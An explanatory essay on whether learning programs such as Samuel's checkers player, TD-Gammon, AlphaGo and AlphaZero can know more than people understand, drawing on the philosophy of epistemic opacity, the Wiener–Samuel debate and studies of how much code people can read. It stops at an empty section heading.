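# Whether a learning program can know more than people can understand

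## What does it mean for a program to know more than people understand?

A learning system is a computer program whose behaviour depends on training with data or experience as well as on instructions that people wrote. Examples include programs that teach themselves board games and the large language models behind chatbots. The people who build such a system can usually explain in full how they trained it, but often they cannot explain what it learned. People were already arguing in 1960, because of Arthur Samuel's checkers program, about whether a program can come to know something that no person understands. Much of the disagreement since then arises because "know", "understand" and "opaque" each have several meanings.

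### Training and what it produces

Most learning systems today are neural networks. A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for words, and multiplies them by other numbers called weights. It adds the results and repeats this many times, with some simple fixed operations in between, to produce output numbers. Designers write the architecture, which determines what gets multiplied and added to what. They also write an objective, a formula that measures how far an output is from the wanted one, and an update rule, which nudges each weight in the direction that improves the score. They choose the data too, but nobody writes the final weights, which result from repeated updates.

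The smallest possible network has a single weight, w, and computes w × x. Suppose the data contain the input x = 2 with the desired output y = 6, and w starts at 1. The network outputs 2, so the objective, the squared error (wx − y)², is 16. The update rule takes the slope of that error, 2x(wx − y), which is −16, and subtracts a tenth of it from w, raising w to 2.6. The next two rounds raise it to 2.92 and 2.984, and it eventually settles on 3. The designer wrote the formula and the update rule, but the number 3 came from the data and appears nowhere in the code.

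That learned program has one weight, and anyone can see from it that the program triples its input. Nobody can do this with billions of weights. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei describes the inside of a modern system as huge matrices of numbers that somehow perform cognitive tasks. He points out that if a delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, somebody programmed it to. But neural networks, in a phrase he borrows from his colleague Chris Olah, are "grown more than they are built". People set the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the mechanisms emerge during training.

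Amodei runs an AI company, Anthropic, and was arguing for more research into the insides of networks, so he had a reason to stress how little people understand them. But philosophers describe the situation similarly. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, observe that nothing about the training algorithm is mysterious, and that students in a first machine-learning class often have to write it themselves. But people generally cannot work out the rules by which the finished network turns inputs into outputs.

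Somebody who complains that "nobody understands this system" may mean the training procedure, the learned program (the network with its final weights) or one particular output. For example, the teams that build networks to predict disease from decades of patient records know how the training went, but Creel reports in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that they often cannot give reasons for a network's decisions. A doctor who reads the output "high risk of heart disease" still knows what it claims, and can eventually find out whether such predictions come true.

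Creel divides the question slightly differently, separating knowing which algorithm a program carries out, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing what happened on one run with particular data and hardware. She adds that a learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that the system learns, so a demand for "the algorithm" is ambiguous. Anybody can print the weights, but publishing them does not settle much either. Duede made this point earlier in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), arguing that a neural network is fully transparent in a purely mathematical sense but lacks a meaning that people can make out.

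### Following, grasping and explaining

"Understand" is a slippery word even for school arithmetic. The education researcher Liping Ma asked teachers in the United States and China what they would do about pupils who were getting 123 × 645 wrong. Askey (1999), in *Knowing and Teaching Elementary Mathematics*, an article about Ma's book of the same name, prints the correct working and the pupils' version:

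```
  Correct        The pupils'
    123              123
  × 645            × 645
  -----            -----
    615              615
   492               492
  738                738
  -----            -----
  79335             1845
```

The lowest grade of understanding is being able to follow each step. A child who has learned the rule for long multiplication can do this with the correct version. Five times 123 is 615, four times 123 is 492, which goes one place to the left, and so on. The child can confirm every line without knowing what the lines are for.

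Grasping the whole calculation at once takes more understanding. Someone who can do this sees the three lines of 123 × 645 as parts of one sum, 123 × 5 plus 123 × 40 plus 123 × 600. They can reject 1845 as the answer without rechecking any steps, because the answer must be larger than 100 × 600.

The highest grade of understanding is being able to explain why the method works, well enough to predict what a change in it would do. Barbeau (2000), in a review of Ma's book, quotes a teacher who explains that the middle line stands for 492 tens, since the 4 in 645 means 4 tens. This explanation makes it possible to see exactly what the pupils did. They treated the 6, the 4 and the 5 all as ones, so they multiplied 123 by 15 and got 1845. According to Barbeau, most of the 72 Chinese teachers looked for the cause of the mistake in this way, while many of the 23 American teachers treated it as a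 slip in procedure. He warns against judging either country by such small samples. Still, many of these arithmetic teachers did not give the reason behind the method.

The mathematics educator Skemp (1976), in *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding*, described instrumental understanding as "rules without reasons" and contrasted it with relational understanding, which is knowing both what to do and why. He tells of a boy who multiplied decimals by ignoring the decimal points, multiplying the whole numbers, and then putting the point back so that the answer had as many decimal places as the two original numbers combined. The rule works for multiplication, but the boy also used it for division and got 4.8 ÷ 0.6 = 0.08, when the answer is 8. He also had a rule for finding the third angle of a triangle. He got ten questions right with it, then got the next five wrong because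 they were about exterior angles.

Skemp acknowledges that rules are quicker and often more reliable on the problems they fit, and that mathematicians use them all the time. But a person who knows only the rule cannot tell which problems it doesn't fit. People who rely on a learned program they cannot explain are in a similar position. They cannot tell from ten right answers in a row what will happen when the questions change.

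### In what sense a program "knows"

A program may be said to know something if it reliably gets it right, as a checkers program does if it keeps finding winning moves, or if people can extract a statement from it and find the statement true. The one-weight network meets both conditions, because it triples numbers and anyone who inspects it can write down "the output is three times the input". With large networks, getting reliable performance is far easier than extracting a true statement.

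Some philosophers would not say that a program knows anything. On a traditional account, knowledge requires truth, justification and belief, and belief is the condition a program seems least likely to meet. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a paper on the epistemology of language models, denies that they have beliefs or know things as people do. It still assesses their outputs as knowledge claims, by whether the system had evidence to support them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a similar dispute among cognitive scientists. Yildirim and Paul credit the models with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that yield useful predictions. Goddu and colleagues reply that the models "don't know anything" in the human sense.

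Other papers are more willing to credit language models with knowledge. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that the models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it, which is roughly an inner structure that causes and explains a pattern of behaviour, and claims preliminary evidence that some of them have. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tests the belief condition experimentally. Language models answered accurately and with high confidence when given the right evidence for a question, but their confidence was low when the evidence was irrelevant. A sceptic can accept this result and remain unconvinced, since it is not obvious that a confidence score that changes with the evidence is a belief.

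This dispute matters less to the question of human understanding than one might expect. If a program prints a formula that turns out to be true and nobody can explain why, people face the same difficulty whether or not the program believes anything.

### Opaque to us now, or to any human

The philosopher Paul Humphreys supplied the standard vocabulary for that difficulty in his work on computer simulations. In 2004 he called simulations epistemically opaque because most of their steps "are not open to direct inspection and verification". *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) quotes this passage and extends the idea to neural networks. Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009) defines two kinds of opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know every epistemically relevant element of the process at t. It is *essentially*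 epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements.

Plain opacity can go away. Physicists now solve many equations step by step on a computer because nobody has an exact solution, and Humphreys accepted that if mathematicians found one, the opacity between the model and its result would disappear. Essential opacity, when applied to human beings, is permanent and holds for everyone. Humphreys thought that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to people, because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. He called the resulting problem, that people have to evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities, the anthropocentric predicament.

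Both definitions make opacity relative to somebody, and Zednik stresses in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) that no system is opaque in itself. The definitions are also strict, because one unknown element makes a process opaque, and by that standard most machines are opaque to most people. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, prefers to treat opacity as a matter of degree. Creel objects to the appeal to speed, arguing that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to watch but can still be examined afterwards.

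The philosopher Newman objected more bluntly, blaming opacity on bad engineering. He argued that software with a good modular structure is not opaque, because people can find and correct its errors. Durán and Formanek report this view in *Grounds for trust* (2019) and reply that software engineering also creates genuine opacity. Even if Newman is right about simulations, his remedy needs an engineer to lay out the modules, and nobody does this for the weights of a trained network.

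Humphreys later wrote about networks too. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) recounts that he and Alvarado asked whether some of the networks' representations are "permanently unknowable". They were right to put it as a question. It is easy to show that nobody has understood a given network yet, but showing that no human ever could requires an argument about human limits, not just a list of failed attempts.

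### Understanding and verification

Verification means establishing that a result is correct, whether or not anyone understands why. To verify that 123 × 645 is 79335, it is enough to divide 79335 by 645 on a calculator and get 123. Understanding the method does not verify the result, since a teacher who can explain place value well may still write 616 instead of 615 when multiplying 123 by 5.

A person can verify a result without understanding it, but someone should understand the check, because checks differ in what they catch. Casting out nines, for example, tests a multiplication by adding up the digits of each number until a single digit is left. Both 123 and 645 reduce to 6, and 6 times 6 is 36, which reduces to 9, so their product must also reduce to 9. The correct product, 79335, does, but so does the pupils' wrong answer, 1845. The method always misses their mistake, which was not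 moving the lines to the left. Moving a line one place to the left multiplies it by ten, which doesn't change its remainder on division by nine, and the method tests only that remainder.

Duede and Davey reach a similar conclusion from the Four Color Theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. In 1977 Appel and Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 cases and had a computer check them, which took more than a month. No human has checked the whole proof by hand. The philosopher Tymoczko concluded in 1979 that mathematics had become partly experimental, because belief in the theorem now depended on assuming that carefully written programs reliably output truths.

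Burge, another philosopher, disagreed. He argued that Appel and Haken relied on the machine to do their own reasoning for them, just as a mathematician relies on her memory of having proved a lemma without running an experiment on her own brain. Duede and Davey side with Burge, and they call the program transparent because the programmers knew what procedure the machine was following at every moment. By Humphreys's definition, one could just as well call the month-long run opaque, since nobody knew every step of it. Which label fits depends on whether the relevant elements are the individual steps or the rule that generates them.

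A neural network could replace the program. It would be trained on graphs (diagrams of dots and lines that represent maps) that mathematicians had already sorted by whether four colours are enough. Suppose it made no mistakes in tests on new graphs, and then classified all 1,834 cases as four-colourable. Duede and Davey deny that the mathematician would then know the theorem on purely rational grounds, because nobody would know what procedure the network had carried out. At best, she could rely on its track record, as she might with a genius whose explanations no one can follow.

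One proposal is to have the opaque system produce a proof, then check it with an ordinary program whose rules people understand. On this view, if the proof passes, people know the theorem, even when the proof is too long for anyone to survey. This is no longer hypothetical. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, describes how the checker of the programming language Lean accepted about 17 million lines of code as a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

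Checking one output this way does not make the learned program any easier to understand, and the next output will need its own check. This raises three important questions. Can training put something into a program that no one, including its designers, understands? If so, how can people establish that the program's outputs are correct? And can people still use a result that they cannot explain, or perhaps cannot even check?

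## Can a program learn what its programmer does not know?

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a set of notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. In the last note she explained step by step how the engine could compute the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in many parts of mathematics. She also warned that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

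In Lovelace's own example, somebody who orders the engine to compute a Bernoulli number has to know the procedure but not the number, and would have little reason to run the engine if they already knew it. So her claim is that a person must already know the method a machine uses, even if nobody knew the answers it prints.

Alan Turing replied to Ada Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wrote that machines often surprised him, mostly because he hadn't worked out carefully enough what they would do. He thought people who denied that machines could surprise us wrongly assumed, as philosophers and mathematicians often do, that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it.

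Turing also suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He predicted that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but could still predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. In ordinary programming, programmers aim to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Since the teacher has given up that aim, Turing found it strange to say that the machine does only what we know how to order it to do.

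### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel of IBM soon supplied a test case. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he described a program that learned to play checkers better than he did.

No computer could do this by following every line of play to the end. Gilbert Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a Fortune article, put the number of choices in a game at 10⁴⁰, too many for the fastest computer to go through in the age of the universe. Samuel's program looked only a few moves ahead, scored each position it reached, and picked the move with the best score it could count on if the opponent made the best replies.

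The score was a weighted sum. Samuel listed 38 features of a checkers position that he thought might matter, such as control of the centre and the number of moves open to each side. The program used 16 of them at a time, multiplied each by a weight and added up the results:

```
score = w1 × f1 + w2 × f2 + ... + w16 × f16
```

Samuel chose the features. He left it to the program to find the weights, including whether each should be positive or negative.

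The program found the weights by comparing its evaluations with later ones. A simplified version might have two features, mobility with a weight of 2 and centre control with a weight of 3. If the program is ahead by 2 on mobility and behind by 1 on centre control, it scores the position at 2 × 2 + 3 × (−1) = 1. One turn later, it looks ahead from the new position and gets a score of 5. The later score takes account of more of the game, so the earlier one was probably too low. Mobility had raised the earlier score and centre control had lowered it, which is a reason to give mobility more weight and centre control less.

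One comparison is weak evidence, so the real program kept a running record of how each feature correlated with these errors and used the correlations to set the weights. If a feature repeatedly had the weakest correlation, the program moved it to a reserve list and tried another.

A program that checks its evaluations only against its other evaluations would never find an error if it scored every position as zero. Sutton and Barto explain in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that Samuel tried to prevent this by giving a large, fixed weight to the difference in pieces. The program could learn what tends to win pieces, but the judgment that winning pieces was good came from Samuel.

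He also tried a simpler method, rote learning, in which the program stored positions along with the scores it had calculated by looking ahead from them. If a later search ended at a stored position, the program could use the stored score, which in effect let it look further ahead than it had time to. Rote learning helped most in openings and endgames, while adjusting the weights produced better play in the middle of the game.

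Samuel reported that his program became a better player than he was after 8 to 10 hours of play. This was a modest standard, and fairly good amateurs found the program "tricky but beatable". In 1962 it won a game in a publicised match against Robert Nealey. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* describes how people exaggerated this single win over the years. Many came to believe that computers had solved checkers, and researchers largely ignored the game for more than 25 years.

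Samuel, who by his own account was no expert player, wrote a program that came to beat him, but accounts conflict on whether it kept doing so. Burck wrote in October 1964 that it "now consistently beats him". Norbert Wiener wrote in *God and Golem, Inc*, whose preface is dated August 1963, that the program beat Samuel fairly consistently for a considerable period, but that Samuel then studied and practised until he could win again.

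Samuel's ignorance of his program was quite limited. He could have copied its 16 weights onto an index card and labeled each with its feature. But he could not have told from the card which move the program would choose in a complicated position, or whether the move would be good.

### The exchange in *Science*

Wiener was a mathematician at MIT who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In December 1959 he gave a lecture that *Science* published on 6 May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His evidence included the checkers program, which could outplay its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training. People who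 had played against such programs told him that the programs showed originality, both in their tactics and in the weights they gave to different parts of their strategy.

Wiener accepted that people might, in principle, eventually understand everything a machine does. But this could take generations, and a machine that works much faster than people may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so. Similarly, a driver may know how to brake but see a wall too late to stop.

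Wiener made a similar comparison with locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot sense his position, so he can't stand up. Likewise, an operator who has an off switch but cannot follow what the machine is doing may not know when to press it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner might go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

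Newspapers compared Wiener to Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who had predicted that machines would take over, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*. Arthur Samuel's answer appeared in Science on 16 September 1960, under Wiener's title with "A Refutation" added. In its best-known lines, collected in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie". It has no will, he argued, and barring the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions it derives from them by rules the programmer specified.

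Burck reports that Samuel also expected programs that modify their own rules, programs that modify how they modify them, and machines that design more powerful machines. But in his view, a machine would do none of this until somebody had shown it how to proceed, and people would have to understand even more than before to show it. So he thought the people who originate the machines would stay on top.

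The remark about the genie was aimed at Wiener's examples, which included the sorcerer's apprentice and the genie in the Arabian Nights, but it rather missed their point. Wiener told these stories because the magic in them does exactly what somebody asked for. His factory makes too many bottles because its owner gave it the goal of making bottles. He feared that a machine trained on a war game would pursue victory on points at the cost of national survival if the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted. Wiener's examples are consistent with Samuel's statement that the machine's intentions come from the programmer, and the stories depend on it.

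They did disagree about whether people must understand what they put into a program. Wiener returned to this question in *God and Golem*, where he conceded that the designer had built the program's unexpected intelligence into it "in one sense", but denied that the designer must have foreseen all of its new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them, Wiener argued, he should have had no difficulty in beating the program.

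Losing to a program does not prove that it knows something its programmer does not. A person who fully understands long multiplication will still lose a race against a pocket calculator. Samuel explained his own defeats similarly. As Burck recounts, he insisted that the program used no information or techniques "unknown or unknowable to man". Its perfect memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would take a person years.

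The checkers program could not settle which of them was right, because it was fast and had also learned something. Still, some of their contemporaries were already losing patience with the general slogan. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1962) recalled hearing repeatedly at conferences that a computer, unless it breaks down, does only what its program tells it to do. He thought this cliché had helped explain early computers to outsiders but was becoming less convincing now that computers played checkers and proved elementary theorems.

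Samuel never came to share Wiener's later fears about automation. In March 1981 he drafted comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani on an older paper by Wiener. Samuel (1981) liked the paper, in which Wiener had located the danger of machines in "our own stupidities and shortcomings", and thought this conclusion still valid. He described Wiener's later attitude as an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He held this view even though he predicted, in the same drafts, that computers would soon handle many tasks that people had thought only humans could do.

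### What it means to put something in

The game of Nim is simple enough to show what is right and wrong in Samuel's claim. Two players face several piles of counters. On each turn a player takes as many counters as they like from one pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Suppose the piles contain 3, 4 and 5 counters, and it is your turn. The rules determine that there is exactly one winning move, but most people who have just read them can't say what it is.

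Charles Bouton published the method for finding the winning move in 1901. The player writes each pile as a sum of different powers of two, so that 3 is 2 + 1, 4 is 4, and 5 is 4 + 1. The player then makes a move after which every power of two appears an even number of times. Piles of 3, 4 and 5 give two 4s and two 1s but only one 2, so the winning move is to take two counters from the pile of 3. This leaves 1, 4 and 5. Any move the opponent makes next will leave some power of two appearing an odd number of times, and the player can always make every count even again, until the player takes the last counter.

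Bouton added no information to the rules of Nim. Anyone with enough time could have derived his method from them, and a computer could find the winning move by trying every possibility. In this sense Samuel was right about checkers. If a program learns only by playing itself, its code, the rules and any random numbers it uses completely determine its final weights. If it also learns from human games, people supplied those games too.

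He was also right about goals, at least for game-playing programs, which aim to win because someone wrote down what counts as winning. Wiener himself stressed that a learning program needs a clear criterion of success, and that nothing could learn croquet as Alice played it in Wonderland, because the Queen of Hearts kept changing the rules.

But someone can have the rules without having knowledge they can use. Philosophers call the assumption that people know everything their knowledge implies *logical omniscience*. It is a well-known problem for the standard logic of knowledge, which Jaakko Hintikka introduced in 1962, because on that theory anybody who knows the rules of checkers also knows how a perfect game ends. Nobody knew this until Schaeffer and colleagues announced in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible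 positions, and dozens of computers had been working on the problem almost continuously since 1989. Mathematicians likewise know their axioms without knowing everything that follows from them, so they can still learn something new from a machine's proof.

Samuel may not have known the right weights, but he knew how to order the machine to find them, so Lovelace's point about methods could still apply to him and to the programmer of any learning system. However, Lovelace's procedure produced a number, whereas Samuel's produced a way of playing checkers, which is itself a method, and one he did not know in advance. Learning systems are therefore a counterexample to Lovelace's claim if she meant that people must know the method by which a machine gets its answers. If she meant only that somebody must know how to start the process, her claim holds but implies very little about what people understand.

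It is still fair to be unimpressed by this program, because Samuel supplied all 38 features. Most of its checkers knowledge was arguably his, and the learning only tuned it. The program also didn't discover anything about checkers that strong players didn't know. Other researchers removed both limitations over the next six decades.

### Backgammon

Gerald Tesauro, who also worked at IBM, built the backgammon program TD-Gammon in the early 1990s. It used a small neural network to estimate each side's chances of winning and chose moves that led to favourable estimates. It learned by playing against itself, starting from random weights. After each move, training nudged the previous estimate towards the new one, much as in Samuel's method. At the end of the game, it nudged the last estimate towards the actual result. Because real wins and losses corrected the estimates, Tesauro did not need a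 fixed weight like the one Samuel had put on pieces.

The earliest version of TD-Gammon received only the positions of the checkers. After about 300,000 games against itself, it played roughly as well as the best earlier backgammon programs, which had relied on human knowledge. Tesauro then added features that experts use and trained the program for longer. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) reports that a version trained on 1.5 million games lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games.

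This program did change what experts believed. With an opening roll of 4 and 1, good players used the 4 to move a checker from their 13-point to their 9-point, and they usually used the 1 to "slot", moving a checker from the 6-point to the 5-point, where it stood alone. The player could cover the lone checker on the next turn and hold a valuable point, unless the opponent hit it first and sent it back to start again from the far end of the board.

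TD-Gammon instead used the 1 to separate its two back checkers, moving one from the 24-point to the 23-point. Players can test such a choice with a rollout, playing on from each of the two positions thousands of times with random dice and comparing the average results. The program's move did better in rollouts, and Tesauro reported that slotting had all but disappeared from tournament play.

Samuel's explanation of why machines win doesn't fit TD-Gammon well. The program looked only a move or two ahead, and experts thought it was strongest at judging vague positions where exact calculation is hopeless. It was weaker in some endgames, where calculation matters most. But its discovery did not stay hard to understand for long. Players could describe the new move in a few words, test it and discuss the risks of the old one, even though nobody had derived it from the network's weights.

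### Go and chess

Twenty years later the London company DeepMind built AlphaGo to play Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. Silver and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016) that they first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from their games. It predicted the player's move 57 per cent of the time. They then improved the program by having it play against itself, and trained another network to estimate who would win from a given position. During a game, AlphaGo combined these networks with a search through possible sequences of moves.

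In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, on 10 March, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Go players had long considered the fifth line too high for that kind of move so early in the game. One commentator thought it was a mistake, and Lee spent more than ten minutes on his reply. AlphaGo won the game, and the match four games to one.

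Cade Metz reported in Wired that DeepMind's David Silver checked the program's records to see how it had chosen the move. AlphaGo had estimated the probability that a human would play there at about 1 in 10,000, based on what it had learned about human play. Its search favored the move anyway because the continuations looked good.

This number measures only how unusual the move was, though people often quote it as a measure of how far AlphaGo had gone beyond human knowledge. Lee's play in the fourth game illustrates this best. He found a brilliant move, his 78th, to which AlphaGo had also given odds of about 1 in 10,000, and the program answered badly and lost. Most moves that a human would almost never play are bad, so the evidence that move 37 was good comes from the course of the game and from later analysis, which professionals could follow. Still, nobody at DeepMind had told AlphaGo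 to play it, and the human games in its training data favored other moves.

AlphaGo began by learning from human games, so a critic could still say that people had supplied most of its knowledge. That objection did not apply to AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017 and described fully in *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go Through Self-Play* (2018). Silver and colleagues gave it the rules of each game but no human games, opening books or list of features to look for.

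For each position, AlphaZero's network produced a probability for each legal move and a prediction of the final result, where a win counted as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Its weights were random at the start of training, so both outputs were useless. Before each move, the program used the network to guide a search of 800 simulated continuations. The search usually gave a better choice than the network's first guess because it could follow up the consequences of a move. Training then adjusted the weights to bring the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its prediction closer to the actual result of the game. The next searches were better because the improved network guided them.

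Learning chess took the program nine hours on thousands of specialised processors, during which it played 44 million games against itself. It overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, after about four hours. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

AlphaZero did so while examining about 60,000 positions per second, against 60 million for Stockfish. By Samuel's account of machine superiority, Stockfish should have won, since it did far more of the rapid, detailed searching he had in mind. Speed still mattered to AlphaZero. Each of its evaluations took much more arithmetic than Stockfish's, and a person playing one game an hour without sleeping would need about 5,000 years to play the 44 million games it trained on. But AlphaZero used this speed to acquire the better judgement that won the games.

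People already knew much of what AlphaZero learned. During training it discovered the most common human openings by itself and played them often, which suggests that centuries of human study got much right. Some of its chess concepts were new enough that researchers later taught them to grandmasters. Nobody had programmed in either kind of knowledge, except in the sense that the rules of chess contain it, as the rules of Nim contain Bouton's method.

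Each of the 16 weights in Samuel's program belonged to a feature he had named. AlphaZero's network had more than 20 million weights, and its designers had not assigned a meaning to any of them.

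## How much of a large program can one person understand?

People lose track of ordinary software too, even though it looks like the opposite of AlphaZero's network. People wrote its instructions and chose the names in it, and anyone who knows the programming language can read a line and say what it does. A very short program is enough to show how this happens.

Suppose an online shop adds £6 for delivery to orders under £50. Later, another programmer adds a 10 per cent discount for members:

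```
total = price of the goods
if the customer is a member: total = total × 0.9
if total < 50: total = total + 6
```

Each line does what its author wanted. But if a member buys goods worth £52, the discount brings the total down to £46.80, the delivery charge then applies, and the member pays £52.80, while a non-member pays £52. Either programmer could have understood their own line perfectly and still missed the problem. The problem is easy to spot in three lines, but a program with 20 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million.

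### Programs that nobody understands

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought many programs had already grown beyond anyone's understanding. *Science and the Compulsive Programmer* (1976), a chapter of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, describes programmers who build systems without a plan and leave no documentation, so only the author, if anyone, understands the structure. When part of such a system fails, the programmer patches it until the visible problem goes away. The patch may affect other parts, and because nobody has a theory of the whole system, people can discover these effects only piecemeal, by experiment.

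Weizenbaum also argues more broadly in the book about the giant systems that governments and companies had come to rely on. Teams worked on these systems for years, and most of the original programmers had left by the time they came into use. The people who remained did not know the rules by which the systems reached their decisions. They also could not safely make large changes, which might break a system beyond repair, so it could only grow. Weizenbaum thought that Wiener's warning of 1960 had already come true, even though these programs had become incomprehensible without having to learn anything.

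Marvin Minsky (1967), also at MIT, had noticed the same thing while arguing against the slogan that computers do only what people program them to do. *Why Programming Is a Good Medium* describes how a program grows through patches that its programmer only partly understands. Eventually the programmer cannot predict what the program will do, and "begins to hope instead of know".

Whether someone can understand a program depends on who they are and what they need to understand it for. In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, Rosenberg (1980) denied that incomprehensibility is a property of a system in the way that colour is a property of an orange. An airline's reservation system might be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. Weizenbaum was mostly worried about people in the analysts' position. He had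 no measurements of how much they understood, so his argument better supports the claim that programs can grow beyond their maintainers' understanding than the claim that most large programs have done so.

### A theory in the builders' heads

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers mainly produce a theory, and that the program's text is secondary. He used "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, in which someone has a theory of an activity if they can do it and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world and why it is the way it is, and can see how best to change the program when people want something new from it. These abilities come close to explaining why the program works, which is the highest grade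 of understanding.

Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a machine. One group had written a good compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code, full documentation, notes on the design and personal advice from the first group. But in several major cases it proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity, and did not use existing features that the documentation discussed at length. The first group spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing design. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but many kinds of additions had made it useless.

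He also described a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for several years, beginning while it was being designed. They relied on the annotated code and what they already knew, and could not think of other documentation that would help. Programmers at the sites that used the system had documentation and full guidance, but regularly ran into difficulties that the first group could easily clear up.

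In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if it keeps running and producing useful results. He claimed that nobody can revive a dead program from its documentation alone, and that a new team would usually do better to throw away the code and start again.

Naur's cases, which came from his own experience or from people who told him about theirs, show only that some capable programmers failed to get the theory from some documents. Better documents or more time might have helped. Naur also allowed that a team trying to revive a program might end up with a theory different from the original. If the new theory let the team predict what changes to the program would do, it would be odd to say that they did not understand the program.

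### Working memory and reading speed

Psychologists have measured one limit that programmers face, the capacity of working memory, which people use to keep information in mind while they do something with it. George Miller's review *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) found that people could typically repeat back about seven items, such as digits or words, after hearing them once. Later experiments made it harder to rehearse or group the items. Luck and Vogel (1997) briefly showed people a set of coloured squares, then showed it again about a second later, sometimes with one colour changed. People noticed the change almost perfectly with up to three squares, and did worse as the number rose from four to twelve. Nelson Cowan (2001) reviewed many experiments of this kind and put the limit at three to five chunks.

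A chunk is whatever a person can remember as a single unit, and experts have bigger chunks. McKeithen and colleagues (1981) asked programmers with different levels of skill to memorise a short program. Experts recalled far more of it than beginners did, but they lost most of this advantage when the experimenters scrambled the lines. An expert can remember six lines as "the loop that finds the largest number" only if the lines are in an order that forms that loop.

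Working memory limits how many unfamiliar parts of a program somebody can compare at once, which makes it hard to grasp the program as a whole even after following every step. It does not set a maximum number of lines that somebody can understand, because programmers can reread code, take notes, and learn over the years to group code into larger chunks.

Reading speed sets a limit that is easier to calculate. Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of programs, of 371 and 246, from a training course in which developers reviewed their own work and recorded their time and mistakes. After allowing for differences in ability, they found that slower reviews caught more defects, and that 200 lines an hour or less was an effective rate. Even then, code reviews found only somewhat more than half of the defects. A stranger reading a large system would probably do worse, because these programs were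 short and the reviewers had written them.

A study at Cisco found a somewhat higher limit. SmartBear, which sells code-review software, studied 2,500 reviews by 50 programmers over ten months. In 87 per cent of reviews done faster than 450 lines an hour, reviewers found fewer defects per line than average. The study was observational, and some reviewers may have read faster because the code was simpler.

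The table estimates how long one person would need to go through Bun, Naur's monitoring system and the machine-checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, assuming 200 lines an hour and a working year of 2,000 hours. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), written by Bun's creator, gives the size of its code as 535,496 lines, excluding comments.

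| Code | Lines | Hours of reading | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naur's monitoring system | 200,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Bun before its rewrite | 535,496 | about 2,700 | 1.3 |
| Riemann Hypothesis proof | 17,000,000 | 85,000 | 42.5 |

Naur's fault-finders had several years, enough time to read their whole system more than once. One person could also read Bun in 16 months, if it stopped changing during that time. But reading the proof would take an entire career, or 21 years at twice the reading speed. A proof assistant can verify the proof without anyone reading it, but a person would still have to read it to understand it. These figures are underestimates, because they leave no time for rereading forgotten parts or working out how distant parts affect each other.

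### Understanding code without reading it

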